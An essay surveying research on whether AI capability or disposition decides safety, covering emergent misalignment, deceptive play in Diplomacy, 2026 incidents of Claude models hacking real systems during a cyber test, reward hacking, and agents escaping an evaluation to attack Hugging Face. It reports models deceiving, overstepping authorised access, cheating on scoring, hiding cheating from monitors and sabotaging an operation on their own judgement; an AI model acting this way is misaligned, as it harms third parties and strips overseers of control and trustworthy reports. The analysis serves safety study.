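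In one memoir, the humans take great satisfaction in killing anteaters that come near an ant colony, so they have covered much of the land with anteater farms. They release each anteater right beside the ants and spear it at once, though sometimes it eats many ants first, which saddens them. If the ants understood this, they would rather have no humans. But they could never have forbidden the farms, because they have no concept of a farm, whereas people who worry about a superintelligence making paperclips can at least foresee that outcome.

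The ants' obvious remedy is to restrict the humans to actions that an ant would recognise. Another memoir describes well-meaning humans who obey this rule. When a deadly fungus arrives, they identify it and lead infected ants away from the others. They could also develop a medicine, but the rule forbids it because ants couldn't understand it. Many colonies collapse because of a rule that was supposed to protect them.

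A third group of humans tries to work out what the ants would want if they could understand everything humans do. The narrator is a spaceship engineer for the Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences. The Council has decided, after some controversy, that certain ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light, so that time would pass more slowly for them and they could see other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that such questions have a right answer, because an ant that could understand them would be a very different creature. The Council could try to maximise the ants' pleasure minus their pain, but that would be mostly its own idea of what was good for ants.

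The ants have a problem even if the humans mean well. Loose instructions permit harms that no ant could imagine, while tight ones also rule out help that is beyond their imagination. If the ants leave the humans to guess what they want, the ants no longer decide what happens.

*Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (Tegmark, 2014) describes a related difficulty, in which an instruction stops making sense as the machine learns more. Tegmark imagines an AI told to maximise the number of human souls that go to heaven. It begins by encouraging compassion and church attendance, then discovers that there are no souls. He thinks a goal such as making human life more meaningful might also turn out to be undefined.

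Conitzer thinks people could feel more comfortable leaving decisions to a superintelligence if moral realism is true, since it would probably be better than they are at discovering what is right. But he points out that people might not like the answer. For instance, it might be right to let humanity die out gradually and fill the universe with a society of lizards.

This problem is real but much less frightening than Hawking's flooded valley. Dog owners face a mild form of it at the vet. The dog can't ask for an operation and hates the clinic, but a caring owner usually chooses well, because it isn't hard to tell that a dog would rather not be in pain. The ants under the Council are probably doing very well too. Conitzer allows that some of his scenarios may not be that bad, as long as people admit what they would be giving up.

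People could also take a larger part in such decisions than ants or dogs can. A superintelligence could explain an unfamiliar option at least roughly, answer questions, try the option first with a few volunteers and start with reversible steps. A patient AI might wait years for people to decide, even if it was certain what they would choose. But an AI could also get very different answers by describing the same option in different ways. People who had never imagined the option would have little else to judge it by, so the value of their consent would depend on the AI's honesty.

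## What today's AI systems show about temperament and ability

If greater ability automatically brought honesty and caution, nobody would need to work on them separately. Nobody can test this on a superintelligence, but researchers can test it on existing models by changing one thing at a time. They have retrained a single model to behave differently, played comparable models against one another, and given the same work to one copy of a model and to a team of copies. Several accidents in 2026 also showed what capable models do when their actions affect real computer systems.

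### Six thousand pieces of flawed code

Betley and colleagues (2025) found in *Emergent Misalignment* that a little extra training can change a model's behavior on subjects the training didn't cover. They started with GPT-4o, which OpenAI had already trained to be helpful, and trained it further on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning the flaw.

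They then asked the retrained model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. On eight such questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. For example, it said that AIs should enslave humans, and it expressed admiration for Nazis. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

Betley and colleagues ran controls to find out why. A model trained on similar requests with secure code stayed well behaved, so extra training on code was not enough to cause the change. Another model was trained on the same flawed code, but the users in its examples asked for insecure code to use in a computer security class. It also stayed well behaved. The change seems to have come from the kind of assistant the original examples implied, one that would slip bad code to a user who trusted it.

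GPT-4o can't have learned much about the world from six thousand short programs. It could already write insecure code and the kinds of things a Nazi might say. The training mostly changed which parts of its knowledge it used, so the result is the clearest evidence that conduct can change a great deal while ability hardly changes. But the model still answered about four in five of the questions acceptably, so its new conduct was too erratic to count as a settled temperament like a cruel person's.

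Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, investigated why retrained models behave badly on some questions and not on others. Before retraining, they recorded the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it reads a question. These helped predict how well the model would behave on that question afterwards, so some of the later misconduct depended on what the model was like before retraining. They also tried different training schedules to see whether a model could learn the narrow lesson just as well while behaving better elsewhere, but found no strong example.

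The result could be good news, because if one bad habit brings others with it, one good habit might do the same. Developers could then train a few virtues and get the rest without training them directly. Yudkowsky and Soares accept part of this in *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, another page on their book's website. They count it as minor good news because it suggests that fairly weak AIs may be more useful than they had expected, but they don't think it matters much for superintelligence.

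One of their reasons is that a model's learned standard of "good" probably doesn't quite match actual goodness. It may give too much weight to social approval, for instance. They mention the language model Llama 2, which refused on ethical grounds to explain how to gut a fish. Such an error is a nuisance in an ordinary assistant, but a superintelligence would search a far larger range of actions for the one that scored best by its flawed standard. That action might not be good, even if most actions that score well are.

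Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a model can have a concept of goodness without being driven by it. For example, ChatGPT says that nobody should encourage delusions in people with psychosis, but then encourages them itself. Light retraining can make a model profess either virtue or vice, and they think the important question is what determines which persona it adopts.

This objection is hard to answer because the experiment supports it. If 6,000 examples can make a helpful assistant hostile, its helpfulness wasn't firmly established. A more able model's learned behavior might be harder to change, or just as easy, and an experiment on GPT-4o can't show which. But neither objection affects the narrower finding that existing models can behave very differently with the same knowledge and skill.

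### Gentle and ruthless players

Retraining shows that models' conduct can vary, but models need to compete to show whether that variation affects which model prevails. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, had models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 points and the other gets none.

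In a single round, defecting earns more whatever the other player does. Over repeated rounds, cooperating can earn more, because the other player can punish a defection later. Suppose the match has a probability p of ending after each round, and the opponent is "Grim Trigger", a program that cooperates until the first defection and then defects for the rest of the match. Always cooperating earns 3/p points on average, and always defecting earns 5 + (1 − p)/p, so cooperating is better if p is below one half.

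| Chance of ending after each round | Always cooperate | Always defect |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 14 |
| 25% | 12 | 8 |
| 75% | 4 | 5.3 |

Payne and Alloui-Cros used all three of these probabilities. Most of their tournaments began with 24 players: two copies each of ten classic programs, one OpenAI model and one Google model. In each of five phases, every player met every other, and the types that scored above average then multiplied at the expense of the rest. Payne and Alloui-Cros told the models how likely the match was to end and asked them to maximise their total score.

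| Models and chance of ending | Google model's cooperation | OpenAI model's cooperation | Google copies at the end | OpenAI copies at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older, 10% | 63% | 81% | 2 | 2 |
| Older, 25% | 47% | 80% | 2 | 2 |
| Newer, 10% | 85% | 88% | 2 | 3 |
| Newer, 25% | 77% | 87% | 2 | 2 |
| Newer, 75% | 2% | 96% | 16 | 0 |
| Newer, 10%, with a random player added every phase | 84% | 87% | 3 | 2 |

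OpenAI's model was the gentler one every time. It was eliminated once, did slightly worse than Google's once, slightly better once, and otherwise did about as well. Gentleness was therefore a serious handicap only where matches were so short that defectors usually escaped punishment. Even there, Google's model scored only slightly more per move, averaging 2.21 to OpenAI's 2.17. But the rule for how players multiplied rewarded those who scored above the average, and it squared their advantage.

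The ruthless players outlasted the others in that tournament, but they ended up in a lower-scoring population. The only survivors were Google's model and a program that defects first in every match and then copies its opponent. Two players who keep defecting each earn 1 point per round, a third of what each would earn if both cooperated.

Google's newer model was better than its older one at adapting its behavior to the circumstances. It cooperated more than the older model when matches were long, which raised its score. Against a program that repeats any choice that worked and changes any that didn't, it averaged 38, compared with 29 for the older model. When matches were very short, it almost stopped cooperating. Greater ability therefore did not make Google's model steadily gentler or more ruthless. OpenAI's newer model cooperated at nearly the same rate whatever the length of the match.

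The OpenAI model's cooperation may have come from kindness or from bad reasoning. Its instructions were to maximise its score, and in the shortest matches it did the opposite of what they required. The models were also small and are now old, such as GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so a difference of one copy between two models could easily be luck.

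The final tournament included Google's and OpenAI's models, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, a program that tries to infer its opponent's strategy, and one that plays at random. It began with four copies of each. All three language models now cooperated more than 92% of the time. Claude was the most forgiving and often went back to cooperating after an opponent had exploited it. It ended with five copies, compared with six for Google's model and three for OpenAI's. Claude and OpenAI's model cooperated at almost the same overall rate, so that rate alone doesn't explain their different results.

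Players of the prisoner's dilemma can't talk, so they can't lie, but players of the board game Diplomacy negotiate in private and can break their promises. Alex Duffy's AI Diplomacy project (2025) had leading language models play the game against one another. OpenAI's o3 was the most successful, largely because it deceived the others. In one game, it drew Claude Opus 4 into a coalition by promising a four-way draw, which the rules did not allow, then betrayed it and won. This is a better example of a gentle model losing to a ruthless one, although the models also differed in skill.

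Contests like these are most relevant to a future with several AIs of similar strength that deal with one another repeatedly and can retaliate. A superintelligence with overwhelming power over people would face a situation more like the shortest matches, because nobody could punish it in the next round. Someone who had watched Google's newer model only in long matches, where it cooperated about 85% of the time, would not have predicted that it would cooperate only 2% of the time in the shortest ones. Good conduct among equals may come from a gentle temperament or from a correct calculation that bad conduct would backfire, and observers can't tell which until the other side loses the ability to retaliate.

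### When the test was real

The models in these games knew the rules. But in four incidents that Anthropic disclosed between July and September 2026, Claude models misjudged what sort of exercise they were in and broke into real organisations' computer systems. Each was taking a cybersecurity test in which it had to retrieve secret information from a fictional target. The instructions said it had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left it connected. The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours.

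Anthropic published an assessment in September of how far the models themselves were to blame.

| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the systems were real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, from which 15 systems installed it | Kept stating that it was in a simulation |
| An internal research model, roughly as capable as Mythos 5 | Broke into accounts belonging to unrelated third parties | Investigated, decided that it was on a replica of the whole internet, and stopped when it realised its mistake |
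| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name like the fictional target's, and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems after it could not abort its task | Not yet analysed in depth |

In July, Anthropic had described the first three of these incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept referring to the internet as a simulation. On that account, the models meant no harm but misread the evidence, which would be a fault of intelligence.

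Anthropic changed its mind after further experiments on Mythos 5. The company showed separate copies of the model what the computer systems had returned during the incident, without the earlier context. The copies were much more likely to recognise a real system than Mythos 5 had been at the time. So the model could read the evidence correctly, but didn't while working on the task.

Anthropic also restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the incident and edited what it saw. When the signs that the internet was real were clearer, the model was more willing to acknowledge that it might do real harm, but it kept attacking at about the same rate. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Several times during the original incident, it had responded to such a sign by remarking that its next step would work whether or not the internet was real.

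The assessment attributes the behavior to two faults, biased reasoning and recklessness. The models interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and they were willing to do harm to finish. Anthropic found no sign that they had any goal beyond the assigned task, coordinated with other agents, or tried to hide what they had done. This fits a fault of temperament much better than an alien final goal like that of Bostrom's paperclip-maker.

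Someone could reply that recklessness is a matter of goals after all. Suppose an agent chooses whatever maximises

value of finishing the task − λ · expected harm to others

where λ is how much it minds the harm. A reckless agent is then just one with a low λ, and λ is part of what it wants. This may describe Mythos 5 fairly well, since a higher chance of real harm made so little difference to what it did. It doesn't describe Opus 4.7. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 became much less likely to go ahead. It did care whether it had permission, but it almost never checked. Failing to check is a disposition in how an agent pursues its goals, and a machine with excellent goals could have it too.

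According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, complained about a letter in which the company told Congress that the incidents were better understood as the result of a misconfiguration than as "evidence of misaligned goals". Anthropic later retreated from the letter, and Amodei agreed that the company could have handled the matter better. The letter may well have been right about the models' goals, but it was misleading because an AI can attack a stranger's computers without having bad goals.

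The internal research model stopped as soon as it understood the situation, while the equally capable Mythos 5 did not. This difference may reflect luck rather than temperament, because when Anthropic restarted the internal research model from earlier points, it went on attacking in most of the reruns.

Repeated tests are better evidence. Anthropic built a simulated version of the exercise and ran several models through it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Biased reasoning has also generally declined from one released model to the next, and more alignment training reduced it on a separate test. In this family of models, then, recklessness has not simply risen with each generation. However, the 30% is hard to interpret because the newer models acted harmfully only after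 stating, correctly this time, that they were in a simulation.

All of this is a company's judgement of its own products. METR has agreed to investigate independently, with access to the transcripts and staff. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious, but this doesn't give a rate of misconduct, because in most of those transcripts the model had no opportunity to do anything similar.

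Ability determined how much damage the recklessness could do. A reckless model that loses track of its task after ten minutes won't get into anyone's database. Mythos 5 could work for many hours, find another way whenever one failed, and reach systems that nobody had mentioned to it. A superintelligence with the same disposition would presumably get much further before anyone noticed, but the incidents can't show whether a superintelligence would have that disposition.

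### Safe because weak

Independent reviewers still consider the overall danger low even though capable models are sometimes this reckless, and their reason has more to do with ability than with temperament. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. The argument combines claims about what the models can do and what they are disposed to do, including that they are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly and that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone undetected.

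Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if it existed.

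Their review was relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could also veto publication, although it removed nothing. If anything, these conditions would have favoured the company, so they are no reason to discount the criticism.

A model can be safe because it is weak, without this being much evidence about its dispositions. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is the chance that a model is badly disposed, multiplied by the chance that a badly disposed model could cause one. For a weak model the second chance is low, so the overall chance is low even if the model is badly disposed.

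| Chance that the model is badly disposed | If it could succeed 0.1% of the time | If it could succeed 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.001% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 0.05% | 25% |

A weak model poses little risk in any row, so an observer who sees no catastrophe learns almost nothing about which row the model is in. The risks differ between rows by more than 24 percentage points when the model is strong. The safety record of weak models is therefore poor evidence that stronger ones trained the same way will be safe.

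Limited capability is also a safeguard that AI companies are working to remove, and it may not last long if Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, as METR estimates. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk from automated AI research, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Anthropic's report lists as one of its limitations that both capabilities and propensities could change suddenly as models get larger.

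METR's judgement supports the view that intelligence decides most of the outcome, at least for now, because the models' limited abilities reduce the danger more than their good behaviour does. But it also implies that this will change, since once a model can do catastrophic harm, whether it does so depends on its goals, its temperament, and the people and systems that might stop it.

### One agent or nine

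A model's behavior depends on more than its ability and training. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same tasks to one agent and to a team of agents running on the same model. On the team, a project manager divided the work into eight parts for eight programmers, who could not talk to one another.

In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions asked the agents to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both on the test patients, so the agents had to decide which goal to sacrifice. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Catching 27 of them, the fewest that would meet the 95% target, would cost at least $1,445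 per patient. A program that kept to the budget could treat only 14 people, so it would miss at least half the cases.

Single agents wrote programs that protected patients better, catching a larger share of sepsis cases than the programs written by teams of agents. The gap was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, 36 for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

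Results on another task contradict the trend these figures suggest, that the problem gets worse as models become more capable. The agents had to write a program that recommends 50 of 90 news articles, aiming for many views and little misinformation. Teams again did worse than single agents, but Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. Nobody could have predicted how a team would behave from how the same model behaved alone or how its teams behaved on the other task.

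Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists have long studied in human bystanders. On the sepsis task, teams of Mythos Preview agents were less likely than a single agent to test the finished program on real data and to discover that it was missing patients. Teams that did discover this were less likely to try to fix it. Some agents ignored the problem, explained it away or left it to somebody else.

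Each agent's vigilance must have dropped a lot in a team. Suppose an agent working alone tests the finished program 90% of the time (an invented figure). If nine agents decided independently, the team would match that rate with each agent testing only about 23% of the time. The teams did worse than lone agents, so under these assumptions each member would have tested even less often than that.

The statistics fit this explanation. Averaged over all five models, single agents' programs caught 24 percentage points more of the cases than teams' programs. The difference fell to 4 points once Srinivasan and colleagues controlled for whether anyone had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. This is not conclusive, because they observed these steps rather than assigning them at random, and another Claude model identified the steps from the transcripts after being told how each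 run had turned out. On the news task, the explanation held consistently only for Opus 4.7.

Telling the agents to review one another's work did not reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems. The best results came from making one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system, with permission to change anyone's code, and having the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work. This brought the teams close to the single agents' level in almost every case. In another set of tests, teams of eleven or twelve agents wrote consulting proposals, some of them for ethically dubious clients. Adding an independent ethics lead raised the ethical scores of teams running on Opus 4.1 above those of a single agent.

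The job descriptions caused the difference in results, because the model's intelligence and trained dispositions were the same in all these conditions. This is direct evidence for the view that institutions can outweigh both, although the study covers only Claude models, and the goals in both programming tasks conflicted by design.

The teams failed because their programmers were disposed to keep to the job they had been given, which is often what people want from an AI. Mythos 5 would have done no harm if it had kept within bounds in the same way. Whether this disposition is good depends on whether someone else is taking care of what the agent leaves alone.

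The agents in these teams were copies with a shared goal and no reason to cheat one another, but they still let patients die in the test data because each had its own part to finish. They also could not see one another's reasoning. Copies of a superintelligence might have the same problem even if they all wanted the same result. A superintelligence that could merge its copies' memories might avoid the problem entirely, but otherwise it might do harm that none of its copies would have accepted working alone.

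## Whether a chosen temperament would survive training and competition

Srinivasan and colleagues made teams of agents safer by rewriting one job description. A developer that wants an honest and careful superintelligence has a harder task. It must instil those dispositions in training, sell the system against rivals' products, and hand it to users who may want it to behave differently. If any of these steps undoes the developer's work, temperament could still matter enormously, but developers would be unable to choose it.

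### Hiring for every job at once

In *The importance of AI character* (2026), William MacAskill and Tom Davidson argue that getting companies to build AIs with good characters is among the most valuable things anyone can do today. MacAskill, a philosopher, and Davidson both work at Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to superintelligence. They expect AIs to take part in almost all of the world's most important decisions by advising leaders, drafting laws and running organisations, perhaps including armies. AI companies would then be a bit like an employer that fills every job and can choose from a far wider range of personalities than people have.

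They use "character" to mean stable behavioural dispositions that shape, among other things, how an agent handles ethically significant situations. This is broader than temperament because it includes altruism, which depends partly on what an agent wants. It also covers the instructions given to a trained model, as well as the model itself, and any group of AIs that works as one. By this definition, Srinivasan and colleagues changed a team's character when they gave it a safety lead, so some of what looks like the influence of institutions counts as the influence of character.

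The paper gives two examples from Soviet history. In 1983, the officer Stanislav Petrov received a satellite alert that American nuclear missiles were on their way. Protocol required him to report the alert, but he did not report it because he correctly judged it a false alarm. In 1991, the leaders of a coup ordered the Alpha Group, a special forces unit, to storm the building where Boris Yeltsin and the democratic opposition were sheltering. The commanders refused, and the coup collapsed.

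Petrov needed good judgement as well as nerve, so his case is partly about intelligence. The commanders' refusal is a better example of character, and AI could make such refusals much less likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a coup needs twenty officers, each of whom has an independent 10% chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is 88%. If copies of one AI hold all twenty posts, and there is a 10% chance that its makers gave it a character that refuses, the chance of any refusal is only 10%.

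MacAskill and Davidson also describe pairs of futures that differ only in an AI's character. In one pair, a general planning a coup tells the AI building a new regiment to make the regiment loyal only to him and able to break the law. If the AI obeys the law itself but has no rule against creating AIs that don't, it does what he asks. An AI with a different character recognises the plot, refuses and reports him.

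In another pair of scenarios, a company trains an AI to be honest and to care about the greater good, and the military adopts it. The AI decides that an operation is unjust and sabotages it. The president accuses the company of building an ideological weapon, and a competitor's purely obedient model replaces the AI. In the second scenario, the AI has an equally good character but also follows public rules, drawn up with both political parties, about which military work it will do, and it helps with the operation.

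MacAskill and Davidson's *AI character is a big deal* (2026) argues that the difference between the ethical choice and the obedient one matters a great deal, without claiming that the ethical choice is always better. Michael Townsend, commenting on the forum version, objected that not knowing which is better makes the work less valuable. If obedience has a 60% chance of being better, and either mistake would be equally bad, then promoting obedience is worth only a fifth of what it would be worth under certainty. Davidson replied that this is a real trade-off and a good reason to study it.

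### Before, during and after a takeover

MacAskill and Davidson expect most of the benefit to come in worlds where AI does not take over. In those worlds, an AI's character affects whether a few people can seize power, how well leaders decide, how people reflect on their values, and whether countries fear one another's AIs enough to fight.

Character could also change the chance of a takeover. It may be easier to train an AI not to want power than to give it a very specific goal. A risk-averse AI with bad goals might make a deal instead of rebelling, though risk aversion restrains it less as a rebellion becomes more likely to succeed. An AI with several separate safety traits, such as honesty and deference to people, might stay safe even if one failed.

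That last hope depends on the traits failing separately. If three traits each have a 20% chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is 0.8% if the failures are independent, but 20% if they always fail together. In Betley and colleagues' experiment, training a model on flawed code made it hostile in general, which suggests that failures can be closely linked.

Finally, an AI that took over might still have some of the values its makers tried to give it. This is the most speculative part of the case, but if sparing people meant giving up only a tiny share of its resources, such as the sunlight that reaches Earth, a little concern left over from training could be enough for the AI to spare them.

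### How competition could make the choice

MacAskill and Davidson also describe what they consider the main argument against their view, which is that designers' preferences might have little effect on an AI's character. Companies need profits, satisfied users and public approval, and governments want economic and military strength. These pressures could push every leading AI towards the same narrow range of characters, which would be as helpful as possible, willing to do military work, and perhaps flattering. Alternatively, companies could let customers choose the character they want.

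Human instructions further limit what an AI's character can affect. When a task has a correct answer that people can check, character affects little beyond whether the AI gives that answer or withholds it. Someone determined to seize power will ignore an AI's objections, split the plan into innocent-looking tasks, or retrain the model. Betley and colleagues' experiment showed that retraining need not be difficult.

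People could also keep control of the important decisions without watching most of what AIs do, as chief executives now do with their employees. For example, an AI may advise its company to spend more computing power on alignment, and its character may affect how hard it pushes. But people will make the decision, and market forces and the leaders' priorities will probably influence them far more than the AI's advice.

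This is a strong argument about ordinary commercial behaviour. It also implies that a company acting alone can't do much good, because customers who dislike its AI's scruples will switch to a competitor.

### How tight the limits are

MacAskill and Davidson reply that competition still leaves companies plenty of freedom to choose an AI's temperament. Firms with very different cultures succeed, and users often have no fixed idea of what they want. Someone who asks an AI how to vote, for example, might be happy with many kinds of answer. There may also be only a few leading developers, or just one, when the most important choices arise.

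Companies can evidently sell models with very different habits at the same time, at least for now. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, the security company Gray Swan measured how often models cheat on a task's scoring instead of doing the task in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 4.1%. Albeu's *Modelet e OpenAI dhe Anthropic manipulohen më rrallë* gives 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. However, Google's Gemini 4 models were the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in what they read.

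Users may not insist on flattery. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, a model with a reputation for flattering people, many users protested. MacAskill told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he had read many of the complaints and thought people missed the model's friendship more than its flattery. If so, an honest and friendly AI could sell well.

MacAskill and Davidson add that AI may advance too quickly for the market to weed out choices that reduce profits only slightly or moderately. Suppose a considerate AI and a ruthless one each start with half the market, and the ratio of the ruthless one's sales to the considerate one's rises by a fixed percentage each year.

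| Yearly rise in the ratio | Considerate AI's share after 2 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49% | 45% |
| 20% | 41% | 14% |
| 50% | 31% | 2% |

Two years of competition would not eliminate even an AI with a large disadvantage. But the number of times customers reconsider their choice matters more than the number of years. If AI agents did the buying, they could compare products every day, and two years might bring as much competition as ten would otherwise.

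Competition between countries could be harder to escape than competition between companies. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) warns that a race between the United States and China could become a race to the bottom on safety. Each country might fear that the other would reach superintelligence first and gain a decisive advantage. But the paper also says that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. The pressure therefore comes partly from what each government believes about the other, and governments can change those beliefs.

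### Cheap precautions and early habits

Another reply is that some improvements in an AI's character cost the company almost nothing. Constitutional crises, for example, are rare, so an AI's behaviour in one hardly affects its sales, and the company is free to make that behaviour good. This is the best of MacAskill and Davidson's replies on commercial competition, because it applies to the situations where character matters most and holds even if competition determines the rest of the AI's behaviour.

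But rarity also makes the choice harder to carry out, because a maker whose AI almost never meets a constitutional crisis has few chances to discover that training has failed. Tests can simulate a crisis, but an AI that recognises the simulation may behave differently in a real one. Governments also care far more than ordinary customers about what a military AI would do in a coup. MacAskill and Davidson themselves expect powerful people to make demands once AIs can help to overthrow governments.

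They also argue that early choices could last. People who are used to AIs with ethical commitments may be horrified by one that helps with something wicked, while people who are used to AIs as mere tools may see nothing wrong with one that helps with anything legal. Companies will build what people expect, so either expectation would sustain itself. Early models also produce data for later ones and help to build them.

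Their evidence that public opinion could go either way is that attitudes to nuclear power, the pesticide DDT and facial recognition changed a great deal. This is good evidence that people's expectations of AI can be influenced, but weaker evidence that those expectations would last, because opinions that have changed once can change again. A more convincing reason to expect persistence is that each model helps build the next, though small errors could accumulate from one model to the next, as they could if an AI tried to pass its goals on to its successors.

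Together, these replies show that competition leaves developers some choice, but not that developers know how to train an AI to have the character they choose, or that good character would be enough to keep people in charge.

### Losing power to well-behaved machines

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their future without any AI trying to take it. Economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and culture needs people to create it and pass it on. People have some influence through votes and laws, and some because they can withhold their work. If AIs replace people in all these roles, institutions will have less reason to serve people's interests.

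People can lose influence even if every AI is honest and does exactly what its company asks. Suppose every company in an industry would rather keep its human managers, but AI managers cut costs by a fifth. The first company to switch can lower its prices, and the others then have to switch or lose their customers. The companies now need people less, and they can spend some of their profits on lobbying for laws that suit them. People's loss of economic influence thus leads to a loss of political influence, which makes the economic loss harder to reverse.

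The Soviet coup failed because the plotters needed soldiers, and soldiers could refuse. A government with an obedient robot army would not face that check. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training AI with human feedback, has also said that not using AI when rivals are using it carries risks, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). So people may see their influence shrinking and still be afraid to stop using AI.

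One reply is that people would own the AIs and could ask them for help. If everyone had an honest and very intelligent adviser, the advisers could warn people that they were losing control and suggest laws to prevent it. Advice would help most where people don't understand what is happening, and less in the industry above, where every company understands but none can risk going first. The advisers might still negotiate an agreement that all the companies would keep, which human negotiators often fail to do.

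Another reply is that people don't need to work if they own enough. Someone with secure property could live off their land or shares and ignore the competition. In Patel's *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, an earlier interview, Christiano described a typical future in which groups of people still compete for money and military strength, but AIs do more and more of the earning and fighting. People could do well in such a world as long as the law protected what they owned. But the legal system, like other institutions, would depend on them less, and many people own very little.

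The structural argument is strongest against AIs that are merely obedient, because they carry out whatever their institutions demand. It is weaker against AIs whose character includes a commitment to keeping power widely shared. Such an AI might refuse to help a government that no longer answered to its people, as the Alpha Group's commanders refused. But the government could then replace it with a more obedient AI, so the problem of competition remains. Kulveit and colleagues show that good behaviour by each AI may not be enough, but their argument leaves open the possibility that it would help.

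According to Shapira, in *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE*, the computer scientist Stephen Casper is relatively unworried about extinction from a rogue superintelligence. He is more concerned that a handful of companies will control extremely powerful AI while the public grows feeble. He therefore wants to halt research on aligning superintelligent systems with their creators' goals. If the creators are the danger, an AI that faithfully serves them makes it worse. This is a good objection to aligning AI with a few people's wishes, but it gives no reason to prefer an AI that serves nobody's wishes, unless companies would decide not to build an AI they couldn't align.

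### Training for high scores

Yudkowsky and Soares would regard most of this as irrelevant. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superintelligence's goals would determine what happened to everyone, but that nobody can choose those goals with anything like current methods. Like Salib, they think training can leave an AI with goals that differ from what its trainers rewarded.

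Their example is the human taste for sugar, which evolved because sugar supplied energy. People then invented sweeteners that have the taste without the energy. Someone who knew only what evolution rewarded would have been unlikely to predict diet cola. Similarly, a superintelligence might acquire wants in training and then satisfy them in ways that have nothing to do with what its trainers rewarded and that leave no room for people.

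Christiano gave three lectures in Toronto in November 2026, which Christiano and Wiblin (2026) present with a summary in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. According to the summary, current training produces models that aim for high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. Fakti's *Paul Christiano* reports his view that agents penalised for cheating may learn to hide it instead of stopping.

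An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose a model earns 1 point if its work passes a test and loses 1 point if a monitor catches it cheating. Honest work passes 60% of the time, so it earns 0.6 on average. Clumsy cheating passes unless the monitor catches it, which happens 30% of the time, so it earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The monitor catches careful cheating only 10% of the time, so it earns 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Training will therefore favor careful cheating over honest work, and honest work over clumsy cheating. If the tasks get so hard that honest work passes only 10% of the time, it earns 0.1, and training will favor even clumsy cheating over it.

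OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) described an early case of this problem. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) later argued that more capable systems could learn to deceive people to get higher rewards.

The danger became less theoretical in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fakti reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack. They ended up controlling the computers running their evaluation. The summary of the lectures describes this as almost the same path an attempted takeover would follow, except that the agents didn't see people as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely.

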